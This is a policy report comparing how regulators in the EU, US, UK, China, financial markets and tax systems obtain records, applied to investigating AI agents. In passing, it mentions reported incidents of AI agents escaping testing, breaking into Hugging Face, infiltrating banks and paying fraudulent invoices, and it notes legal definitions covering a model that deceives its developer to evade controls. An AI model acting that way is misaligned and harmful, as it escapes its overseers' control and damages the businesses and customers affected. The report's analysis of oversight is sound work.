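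A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

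The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, which poorly describes an unplanned break-in. Article 55 gives the Commission stronger support. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. That fits the theory Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission would not need to show that anyone had put the escaped agents into service.

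The exemption also depends on whether the model was already on the market. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If it was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for those agents. The exemption should not protect a company whose agent causes harm while working for a customer, because that agent is plainly in service.

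### American states: incident reports and audits

State laws on the most advanced models mainly require developers to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but the developer does not have to attach any logs.

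The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not cover an agent that breaks into a company and steals data without hurting anyone, and it does not cover an agent that pays a fake invoice.

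New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A shorter deadline helps a regulator ask for records before they disappear, but the developer still writes the report.

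Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare a company's statements with its internal records, which a state official who receives only a report cannot do. But an annual audit covers many months of past activity, and the auditor, rather than the state, reads the records.

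### Subpoenas and investigative demands

American authorities have stronger powers when they suspect that a company has broken the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. It can do this before bringing a case. The company searches its own files, and someone must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

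The FTC has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. The FTC can make such demands without deciding whether an agent is high-risk or whether its model was on the market. It could send a similar demand to a company that merely uses agents, if it suspected unfair or deceptive practices.

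Two states have gone further. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get records, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and ask the judge to settle disputes. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Mayes would not name the other companies but said her office had been in contact with Arizona banks.

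Contacting the banks makes sense because the state can compare their records with the AI company's answer and may find an intrusion that the company missed or left out. In a criminal case, prosecutors can subpoena records, which leaves the search to the company, or ask a judge for a search warrant, which lets investigators seize the records themselves. A warrant comes close to direct access on a single occasion, but investigators must first describe what they want to seize and show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime.

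These powers reach far more companies than the AI Act's logging rules, but regulators can use them to obtain only records that exist. A company that expects a lawsuit or investigation generally has to stop deleting relevant records. Until it expects one, a café chain in Ohio could run a purchasing agent with hardly any logging without breaking any general law on AI. An investigator with a valid subpoena would then get the invoice and the bank statement, but nothing that explains the agent's decision.

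### Bank examiners

Federal law gives bank examiners standing authority to examine all of a bank's affairs, even when they don't suspect wrongdoing, so they can ask for the logs of an agent that the bank uses to check payments or answer customers. The Bank Service Company Act extends this authority to certain services that outside firms perform for banks, as if the bank performed them itself. An examiner may therefore be able to get records from a bank's supplier as well, whereas a regulator of ordinary businesses would need a separate power to do so.

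The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have begun asking banks about advanced AI. They want to know whether banks use Chinese technology or deploy agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack.

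The reported inquiries consist of questions to banks, and it is unclear how often examiners read agents' logs themselves. Examiners also have no general right to the logs of most of a bank's customers. If the café chain's agent sends a payment order, the examiner can see how the bank handled it but can't generally demand the chain's own log. Claims Journal also reports that large American banks have been blocking outside agents from their customers' accounts. This reduces one risk to the banks, and it means that the agents examiners can review are mainly those the banks run themselves.

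### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would give the US government more access to AI developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in when the government would get to look:

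| Proposal | What the government could examine, and when | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models, through evaluations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Models before release, since developers would need approval | An approval comes before customers put the model to use |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers from the inside, through government evaluators placed in the companies | Still a discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |

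The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI developers, comes closest to the banking model. The evaluators could notice incidents that a company had not reported, or ask for a transcript before anyone deleted it. Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators, but they do not work for the government.

All three proposals focus on developers, so they would do little about records that only a deployer has, such as the café chain's payment limits.

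### The United Kingdom and China

The UK relies mainly on existing regulators. To enforce data protection law, the Information Commissioner can require a company to allow an inspection, show particular documents and let officials watch it process personal data. These powers could cover an ordinary company's agent logs.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a service to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the service's algorithms and other systems operate. Few other laws allow this. But the Act applies to services such as social networks and search engines, so Ofcom could not use this power to watch the café chain's purchasing agent.

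China's 2023 measures on generative AI give officials broad powers over AI services for the public. Providers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply the technical and data support that officials need. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The AI Act sets the same minimum, but only for high-risk systems. A network log may show that an agent contacted a bank without showing why.

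### The powers side by side

| Jurisdiction and power | Trigger | Records reached | Who selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 21 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Reasoned request about a high-risk system | Automatic logs under the provider's control | The authority names them; the provider retrieves them |
| EU, market surveillance and AI Office inspections | Check of compliance with the AI Act | Documents, data and systems relevant to compliance | Inspectors, during an inspection |
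| EU, Articles 91 and 92 | Check of a general-purpose model, or investigation of systemic risk | Developer's documentation and information; the model itself | The Commission specifies them; the developer compiles them |
| EU, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider's account of the incident | The provider |
| California; New York from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developer's account of the incident | The developer |
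| Illinois, from 2028 | Annual audit | Developer's records relevant to the audit | The auditor, within the scope of the audit |
| US, FTC demand | Inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices | Existing documents and data, written answers, testimony | The FTC specifies them; the company searches |
| US, state criminal investigation | Suspected crime | Records named in a subpoena or warrant | The company under a subpoena; investigators under a warrant |
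| US, bank examination | None beyond the bank's supervised status | Bank's records and those of some suppliers | Examiners |
| UK, Information Commissioner | Check of compliance with data protection law | Documents, equipment and processing of personal data | Officials, within the terms of their notice |
| UK, Ofcom | Supervision of an online service under the Online Safety Act | Information, including a live view of algorithms at work | Ofcom specifies what it wants to see |
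| China, generative AI measures | Official inspection of a public AI service | Explanations of data and algorithms; technical and data support | Officials specify them; the provider supplies them |

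## How do financial regulators get the records of trading algorithms?

Financial regulators faced a similar problem long before companies had AI agents. Trading firms let software decide what to trade, it bought and sold faster than anyone could follow, and regulators needed to find out afterwards which program had done what. In Europe, firms keep detailed records of every order and give regulators most of them on request. In the US, regulators can search a pooled database of orders themselves. One US regulator also tried unsuccessfully to get the programs' source code without a subpoena.

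### One order in the European records

MiFID II is the EU's main law on trading in shares and other financial instruments. Its Article 17 covers algorithmic trading, in which a program decides details such as when to place an order and at what price, with little or no human involvement. The most detailed record-keeping duties fall on high-frequency firms, whose programs send and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these firms to record the details of each order immediately after submitting it and to keep them for five years. The regulation's form for these records has 28 fields for the decision to trade and another 35 for the order that follows.

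Suppose a high-frequency firm has an algorithm that trades shares in an oat-milk maker with the firm's own money. The algorithm decides to buy 1,000 shares at no more than €12.40 each. The exchange finds a seller for 400 of them, the price moves, and the algorithm cancels the rest. The firm's records would include these entries (the algorithm's name is invented, but the four-letter codes are real):

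| Event | Main entries |
|---|---|
| The algorithm decides to buy | Algorithm code OAT-07; the share's international code; BUYI (buy); €12.40; 1,000 shares; time of the decision |
| The firm sends the order | The firm's code for the order; the exchange's code for the same order; NEWO (new order); time of submission |
| The firm buys 400 shares | PARF (partly filled); 400 traded, 600 remaining; code of the algorithm that carried out the trade; the exchange's transaction code |
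| The algorithm cancels the rest | CAME (cancelled by the trading firm); time of the cancellation |

The exchange has to keep its own order records, so a regulator can use the shared codes to compare them with the firm's, much as an investigator would compare an agent's log with a bank statement. If the firm left the cancellation out of its file, the exchange would still have a record of it.

The algorithm code goes in the field where the firm would otherwise enter a human trader's national identity number. EU rules require a separate code for each set of program code or trading strategy, and a firm may not reuse an old code for a new algorithm. The form has one field for the person or program that decided on the trade and another for the one that carried it out, because one program often decides to buy and another works out how to split up the order. If several people and programs carried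 out a trade together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility.

The name OAT-07 is of little use if nobody knows which version of the program was running that day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the original version of the same regulation, therefore requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including when it was made, who made and approved it, and what it changed. From these records, a regulator could learn that someone had altered OAT-07 the evening before, and would know whom to question. Investigators of AI agents often have no record linking an action to the version of the agent that took it.

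Regulators also need accurate times to put events at different firms in order. The EU requires high-frequency firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of universal time. The US is less strict. A new proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets, would allow most business clocks to be off by 50 milliseconds, 500 times as much, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). With that tolerance, an order that appears to come 60 milliseconds before another firm's may have come after it. OpenAI's transcripts would have met neither standard because they lacked times for individual actions.

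### What arrives the next day, and what the regulator must ask for

The firm has to report its purchase of 400 shares to its national regulator by the end of the next working day, but not its order for the other 600. Firms and exchanges keep information on orders for five years and provide it when a regulator asks, according to the European Commission's rules on order records.

This matters because some kinds of manipulation consist mostly of orders that never lead to a trade. In spoofing, a trader places large orders they plan to cancel, so that others misjudge demand and move the price. A regulator that looked only at the daily reports would see a few ordinary purchases. It would need some other reason for suspicion, such as a warning from the exchange, to know whose order records to request.

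Regulators can also ask how an algorithm is supposed to work. Article 17(2) of MiFID II requires a firm to tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm. The regulator may then require the firm to describe its strategies, the parameters and limits on its systems, and its main risk controls, either once or at regular intervals. The firm writes this description itself, as a company does with an incident report, but here the regulator can test some of it. If the firm says that OAT-07 never holds more than 5,000 shares, the regulator can check this against the order records.

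### Getting the records without the firm's help

American rules address cases in which a firm refuses to answer a regulator's request for records or no longer exists. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 governs the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. For years it required broker-dealers with electronic records to hire an outside party that could access and download them. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the outside party had to promise in writing to supply information promptly to the SEC and other securities regulators. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules* explains that the promise applied when the firm did not or could not produce its records.

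For an AI agent, the equivalent would be an outside company that could open the deployer's logs and had promised the regulator to do so. The regulator would still have to say which records it wanted, but the deployer could not delay the request.

In 2022 the SEC gave firms the option of nominating one of their own executives to make the promise instead, and that executive can appoint up to three specialists to help. The change spares firms the expense and security risk of giving an outsider standing access to their records, but it also defeats much of the arrangement's purpose. An executive who has signed a personal promise has a strong reason to cooperate, but works for the firm under investigation and may be hard to find if the firm collapses.

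Firms that store their records with another company also need a promise from that company. The 2022 rule includes a version for cloud companies that only store the records while the broker-dealer controls them. The cloud company agrees, among other things, not to obstruct regulators' access. Many AI agents also run on rented machines, so a similar promise from cloud hosts could be useful if a deployer went out of business.

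The amendments also let firms keep electronic records in ordinary storage if the system keeps a history of every change. Previously, the records had to be in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) quotes the requirement that the history allow "re-creation of the original record and interim iterations". If the café chain's service company were under this rule and edited its record of what the manager saw, it would have to keep both versions. However, the rule does not require firms to lodge hashes with an outsider, so a firm that could falsify the history itself might still go undetected.

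### The flash crash of May 2010

These rules help a regulator get one firm's records, but they were not much use on 6 May 2010. American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In those minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

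The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, published their joint explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. They reported that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell later at a fixed price. The algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Traders bought and resold the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

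The futures trades were comparatively easy to trace because they all took place on one exchange, which could identify the accounts behind them. Trading in shares was spread over many exchanges and private venues, and no single record followed an order from one to the next. The available records each lacked something important:

- **Electronic blue sheets**, named after the coloured forms that regulators once sent to brokers, identified customers but covered only completed trades. They had no cancelled or changed orders and generally did not give the time of a trade.
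- **The Order Audit Trail System**, which brokers' own regulatory body had built after a settlement with the SEC in 1996, recorded orders but did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange.
- **Exchanges' own records** showed what happened on each exchange, but often not which customer was behind an order or where it had been before.

Combining such sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The sources used different formats, and some shared no field that an analyst could use to match records of the same order.

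The joint report was incomplete even after five months of work. It did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with spoofing the same futures contract on the day of the crash and at other times. He later pleaded guilty, though how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### A database that regulators can search

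The SEC proposed Rule 613 twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. Work on the idea had already begun because trading had become so fast and scattered, but the crash made it much easier to defend. The rule required the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in American shares and options. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The builders declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

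Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. Each of these companies reports its own part, with its own order number and the information needed to match it to the next company's report. CAT's software links the reports and gives the linked set a single number. A regulator can then see where the order went and what happened to each part, including any cancelled parts. Each customer also has a separate code, which lets the regulator follow that customer's trading across brokers.

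Regulators can run this search directly, without telling any broker whom they suspect. With a similar system for agents' payments, a regulator could have noticed that two hundred companies had paid the same fraudster.

Regulators can use the CAT database to explain a crash but not to stop one, because brokers have until the next morning to send in their data. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) nevertheless describes it as a system to "prevent 'flash crashes'". CAT also does not cover futures, so it would not have contained the sales that set off the 2010 crash, or Sarao's orders.

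### The fight over the bill

CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected, mainly because there is far more to record:

| | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025; $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Cost to build | About $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |

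The building costs come from InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*, and the other figures come from the SEC. Much of the growth is due to options. SEC staff calculated that options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC has since allowed the exchanges to scale back some of what the system does, which helps explain the smaller 2026 budget.

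In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the database's costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC replaced the plan with a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Citadel and the American Securities Association went back to court, and SIFMA, the brokers' main trade association, asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*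 (2026). In a separate case in Texas, investors dispute the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the SEC would repeal Rule 613 and have exchanges and brokers send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. Congress would fund the system. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the exchanges remain responsible for the system until the SEC adopts a final rule.

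The proposal suggests that the industry objected more to the cost than to the regulator seeing its orders. Citadel, which had sued twice, told the SEC that it supported funding by Congress, as did Nasdaq and SIFMA, among others. FINRA (2026), the body that supervises American brokers, argued in June that regulators need a consolidated trail to protect the markets. FINRA has a stake in the matter because its subsidiary runs the database, but its argument is hard to dispute when no other source follows orders across all the exchanges.

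### Taking the names out

CAT was originally meant to hold customers' names and other personal details along with their orders. The SEC dropped this plan in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had already collected, including data on foreigners and companies.

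The American Securities Association had called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data had added to the pressure. The system also raises the constitutional question of whether the government may collect so much information about people it does not suspect.

Regulators can still search for a suspicious pattern and see that one customer was behind it. To learn who that customer is, they have to ask the broker, often through the electronic blue sheets that CAT was supposed to improve on. This takes longer, and the broker learns that a regulator is interested. The benefit is that an intruder who copied the database would get trading histories without names, though someone who already knew a few of a person's trades might still be able to pick out the rest.

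### The regulator that asked for the code

The CFTC sought more access than the SEC. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required firms that trade futures by algorithm to store their source code and a history of changes to it. Because the code would have counted as an ordinary business record, CFTC or Justice Department staff could have demanded it at any time without a subpoena.

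Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret. A competitor that obtained it could copy a strategy or trade against it, and the code might not be safe on government computers. Hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, argued that the proposal would take away the protection property owners normally have when the government wants to see their property. A firm that receives a subpoena can dispute it before a judge.

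A year later the CFTC proposed a weaker version, under which staff would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. Giancarlo had voted for the original proposal despite his concerns about source code, but he voted against this version because a special call still gave the firm no hearing in court. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew both versions and instead adopted a short set of Electronic Trading Risk Principles. Under these principles, which don't cover source code, futures exchanges must have rules and controls that prevent disruptions from electronic trading, and must inform the CFTC when a significant disruption occurs.

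The CFTC can still subpoena an algorithm's code when it investigates a particular firm, but it failed to get routine access. The same industry had tolerated handing over records of every order, which suggests that firms are much more willing to reveal what their systems did than how they work. AI companies would probably be similarly reluctant to give regulators direct access to their models and system prompts.

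Losing the argument over code may have hindered the CFTC less than it seems. An algorithm's behaviour depends on the prices it sees, so an investigator who reads the code would also need the market data and settings from that day. Code explains even less of an AI agent's behaviour, because the scaffolding is readable but the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Permission to run the agent on recorded inputs would be more useful to an investigator than a copy of its code.

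### What regulators have said about AI agents

Some of these rules already apply to AI agents, though none was written for them. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading covers any computer algorithm that automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing or price. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, repeats this definition in a briefing for national regulators. An agent that decides when an investment firm buys shares and at what price fits the definition, so the firm would have to give the agent an algorithm code and record changes to its software.

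What counts as a change is less clear. A firm can alter an agent's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of its instructions, without changing the program. If the firm keeps the same algorithm code and does not treat the new sentence as a software change, a regulator could look up the agent's history and find nothing unusual. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in services for retail investors comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it tells firms to record how they use AI, including the data sources, the decision-making process and any modifications.

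In the US, neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specifically for AI by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Lawyers and compliance managers on a panel that PYMNTS covered said that the existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The panel's host sells compliance technology, so it gains if firms worry about this. A broker plainly has to keep an email that an agent sends to a customer, because it is a business communication. It is less clear whether the rules cover the agent's reasoning before it wrote the email, because they list types of document.

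FINRA's 2026 oversight report is the most specific on agents. It warns that an agent's long chains of steps can make its results hard to trace or explain, and suggests that firms work out how to track what their agents do and decide. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs, and recording which model version the firm used and when. These are suggestions, and FINRA did not specify a format or retention period for the records.

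Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The rules for trading are quite detailed because the UK kept the EU's regulation on order records when it left. There is no equivalent of that regulation's 63 fields for an agent that advises customers or handles their complaints.

### How far the comparison holds

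An order fits into 63 fields because only a few things can happen to it. The firm can place, change or cancel it, and the exchange can fill or reject it. Some agent actions are almost as regular. A payment has an amount, a sender, a recipient and a time, and banks already record these in standard formats. But the café chain's agent also reads emails, compares suppliers and writes to a manager, and another company's agent may rewrite software. A form that covered all this would need either thousands of fields or one large free-text box.

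Exchanges also give regulators a second copy of nearly all trading records. Agents act through unconnected banks, websites, mail services and databases, so no company can see all of their activity the way the exchange could identify every seller in the futures market in 2010. An agents' version of CAT would start with scattered records, as regulators did in the share market that year, but the records would be spread across many more places. It would also need reports from many more firms than the few thousand licensed brokers that FINRA supervises, because any business can start using an agent without a licence.

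Cost is another difference. At recent budgets and volumes, CAT costs only one to two dollars per million records, but each record is a short line of codes, far shorter than an agent's transcript. A database of agents' payments might be affordable at a similar cost per record, but one that held everything the agents read and wrote would cost far more and be much more dangerous if somebody broke into it.

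Trading records show what an algorithm did much better than why. The European form has a box for a client's instructions but none for the algorithm's reasons, so regulators mostly infer a motive from the pattern of orders. In Sarao's case, the orders showed that he cancelled nearly all of his largest offers to sell. The clearest evidence that he had meant to came from his messages asking a programmer for a function that would cancel his orders whenever the price came close to them. AI agents may be easier to investigate because people usually give them instructions in writing, so the log could already contain the equivalent of Sarao's messages.

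## How do tax authorities read companies' computer records?

Securities regulators supervise a few thousand licensed brokers, but tax authorities deal with almost every business. They have spent decades working out how to read computer systems that they did not design and that differ from firm to firm. German auditors can search a company's own system. France requires firms to export their accounts in a standard format. In Brazil and Italy, most invoices between businesses pass through government computers as firms issue them.

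### Three ways into a German firm's accounts

German auditors have had the right to access computerised accounts since 1 January 2002, according to an official explanation on the site IWW. Section 147(6) of the Fiscal Code gives them three forms of access. The Federal Ministry of Finance (BMF) explains how these work in a circular, the *GoBD* (2019), which allows the tax office to choose any form or combine them, as long as its demands are proportionate.

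| Form of access | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The auditor reads, filters and sorts the data on the firm's own system | Read-only, with no remote connection |
| Indirect | The firm runs the analyses that the auditor specifies, and the auditor reads the results | Only analyses that the firm's system can already perform |
| Data transfer | The firm hands over a machine-readable copy, which the auditor analyses with the tax office's software | The firm makes the copy; the auditor may not download it |

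Suppose an auditor suspects the café chain of inventing expenses and wants to see every payment above €1,000 made to a supplier in the same week the supplier was added. With direct access, the auditor runs the search on one of the chain's computers. With indirect access, the chain's bookkeeper runs it, so the chain learns what the auditor is looking for. With a copy of the records, the auditor can run this search and any later ones without telling the chain.

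Tax auditors don't need to suspect anything to begin an audit. Germany's upper house approved new audit regulations in July 2026, according to the tax consultancy newsletter WTS's *TAX WEEKLY # 22/2026* (2026). The text, which the Bundestag has published, lets the tax office decide at its discretion whether and when to audit a firm. But an amendment to the GoBD, BMF's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024), confirms that all three forms of access are limited to the current audit, so the office cannot browse the firm's accounts between audits. The amendment also lets firms deliver their data through an online exchange platform and requires the tax office to delete its copy once the resulting tax assessments are final.

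### Who decides which data the auditor sees?

The firm itself must first identify which of its data the tax rules require it to keep, and make those data available to the auditor. If the same system holds other personal or confidential data, the firm must redact them or restrict the auditor's access to them. If it hands over protected data by mistake, the auditor may still use them.

The tax office can check the selection because it can demand an overview of all the information in the system that relates to the required records, including descriptions of tables and fields. BMF gives the example of a business that has archived every cash register sale but provides only daily totals. The auditor can demand the individual sales. The tax office also refuses reports from which the firm has already filtered out some required records, because nobody could check what was missing.

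An AI regulator could use a similar overview. If the café chain had to list every kind of log its agent produced, the regulator could notice that the chain had provided the tool calls but not the model's inputs.

The GoBD also requires firms to document their accounting system and procedures, keep a history of changes, and be able to show that the program versions they describe are the ones they used. They must keep this documentation for as long as the records it explains.

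The rules also cover a problem like the one in the café chain's inbox. A firm that saves an email only as a PDF loses the header, which contains information about the sender, and BMF warns that such losses can count against the firm. But records that satisfy the tax rules may not be enough to investigate an agent. Some electronic invoices contain both a readable page and structured data for software. Since July 2025, firms have been allowed to keep only the structured data unless the page contains extra or different tax-relevant information, according to VATupdate's *German Finance Ministry Updates GoBD for E-Invoicing Compliance Effective July 14, 2025* (2025). If the manager read one bank account number on the page and the agent took another from the data, the difference might not count as tax-relevant, and the firm could delete the page.

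### What happens if a firm cannot produce its records

A firm that fails to provide access can be fined up to €25,000, according to Deloitte's *Digital tax audit*. The effect on its tax bill may be a bigger worry. Properly kept accounts are normally the basis for that bill, but the tax office can estimate what the firm owes if the accounts are unusable. The Fiscal Code now also removes the accounts' protection from such estimates to the extent that a firm does not deliver its data through a prescribed digital interface. Firms therefore have a financial reason to keep records that might prove them right.

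Businesses think this can be too harsh. The finance ministry's proposal for a standard interface for all accounting data was still a discussion draft in June 2026. The tax advisers' association DStV, in *Sicherstellung praxisgerechter und angemessener Ausgestaltung der Buchführungsdatenschnittstellenverordnung* (2026), calls for abolishing the rule that links a missing interface to the validity of the accounts. Eight business associations warn in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf Verordnung zur digitalen Schnittstelle der Finanzverwaltung für Buchführungsdaten* (2026) that firms may have to build separate interfaces for tax and social security inspectors, even though both want much of the same data.

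### One format for every firm

When companies export their records in a standard format, auditors don't have to learn each firm's software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published such a format, the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T), in 2005. The file contains a firm's ledger and its records of customers, suppliers, invoices and payments, and a later version added stock and fixed assets. Portugal, Poland and Norway are among the countries that use SAF-T, but each has modified it, so software written for one country's files may not work with another's.

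France has its own format, the *fichier des écritures comptables* (FEC). Since 2014, firms with computerised accounts have had to give auditors this file at the start of an audit. The standard business version has 18 columns, with one line for each side of an accounting entry. If the café chain were French, its €1,900 payment might appear like this, with some columns left out:

| Journal | Account | Supplier | Document | Description | Debit | Credit |
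|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 401 (suppliers) | Oat-milk supplier | Invoice 2208 | Oat milk | 1,900.00 | |
| Bank | 512 (bank) | | Invoice 2208 | Oat milk | | 1,900.00 |

Account numbers 401 (suppliers) and 512 (banks) mean the same thing at every French firm that uses the general chart of accounts, and the two amounts recorded for a supplier payment must balance. An auditor's software can so run the same tests on a café's records as on a carmaker's. But the two lines look the same whether the money went to the supplier or to a fraudster.

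### Testing the system in Britain, and protecting its code in America

British tax officers have less freedom to search a firm's computers than German auditors. Schedule 36 to the UK's *Finance Act 2008* lets them inspect business premises and demand documents they reasonably need to check someone's tax. But *EM2809*, a page in the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, tells officers that they cannot demand access to a computer system to get the data on it. They have to ask someone the firm's management has authorised to operate it.

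Section 114 of the *Finance Act 2008* lets HMRC check how a computer works if it has been used in connection with a relevant document. HMRC's specialists can examine how a firm set up its system and how different settings would have changed a record. An investigator would run similar tests on an AI agent. HMRC's guidance *CH218400* limits these checks to trained staff, such as its Digital Forensic Group, and outside specialists. They need the owner's permission to operate the equipment and must reverse any changes they make.

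Refusing to help with an HMRC check carries a penalty of only £300, which would deter few companies. If a tribunal has approved the inspection, however, HMRC officers can copy the data or take the computer away. The High Court has upheld the temporary removal of 19 computers and a server, according to Mondaq's *Dramatic extension of HMRC powers confirmed*.

The American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), can issue a summons for a company's records and ask a court to enforce it. Since 1998, section 7612 of the tax code has given special protection to the source code of accounting and tax software. Justia's *Special procedures for summonses for computer software* (2020) reproduces the conditions. The IRS can generally summon such code only if:

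1. it cannot reasonably verify an item on a tax return from the taxpayer's records, or by running the program on the relevant data;
2. it identifies the particular part of the code that it needs; and
3. it decides that its need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets.

If the IRS formally asks for the working program and its data and does not get them within 180 days, it can treat the first two conditions as met, which gives firms a reason to let the IRS run the program. The conditions do not apply to investigations of tax crimes or to software that a firm developed mainly for its own use.

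The IRS must name everyone who will have access to the software, number its copies and delete them afterwards. Source code normally stays at the owner's premises, and outside experts must agree not to work on similar software for two years. IRS lawyers have concluded that these handling rules also cover custom-built software.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked for routine access to trading firms' code but did not get it. The tax rule is a workable compromise, and its order of steps would suit AI agents well. A regulator would first examine the logs and run the agent on recorded inputs, and would ask for the scaffolding's code only if these steps did not answer its question.

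### From yearly audits to invoices in real time

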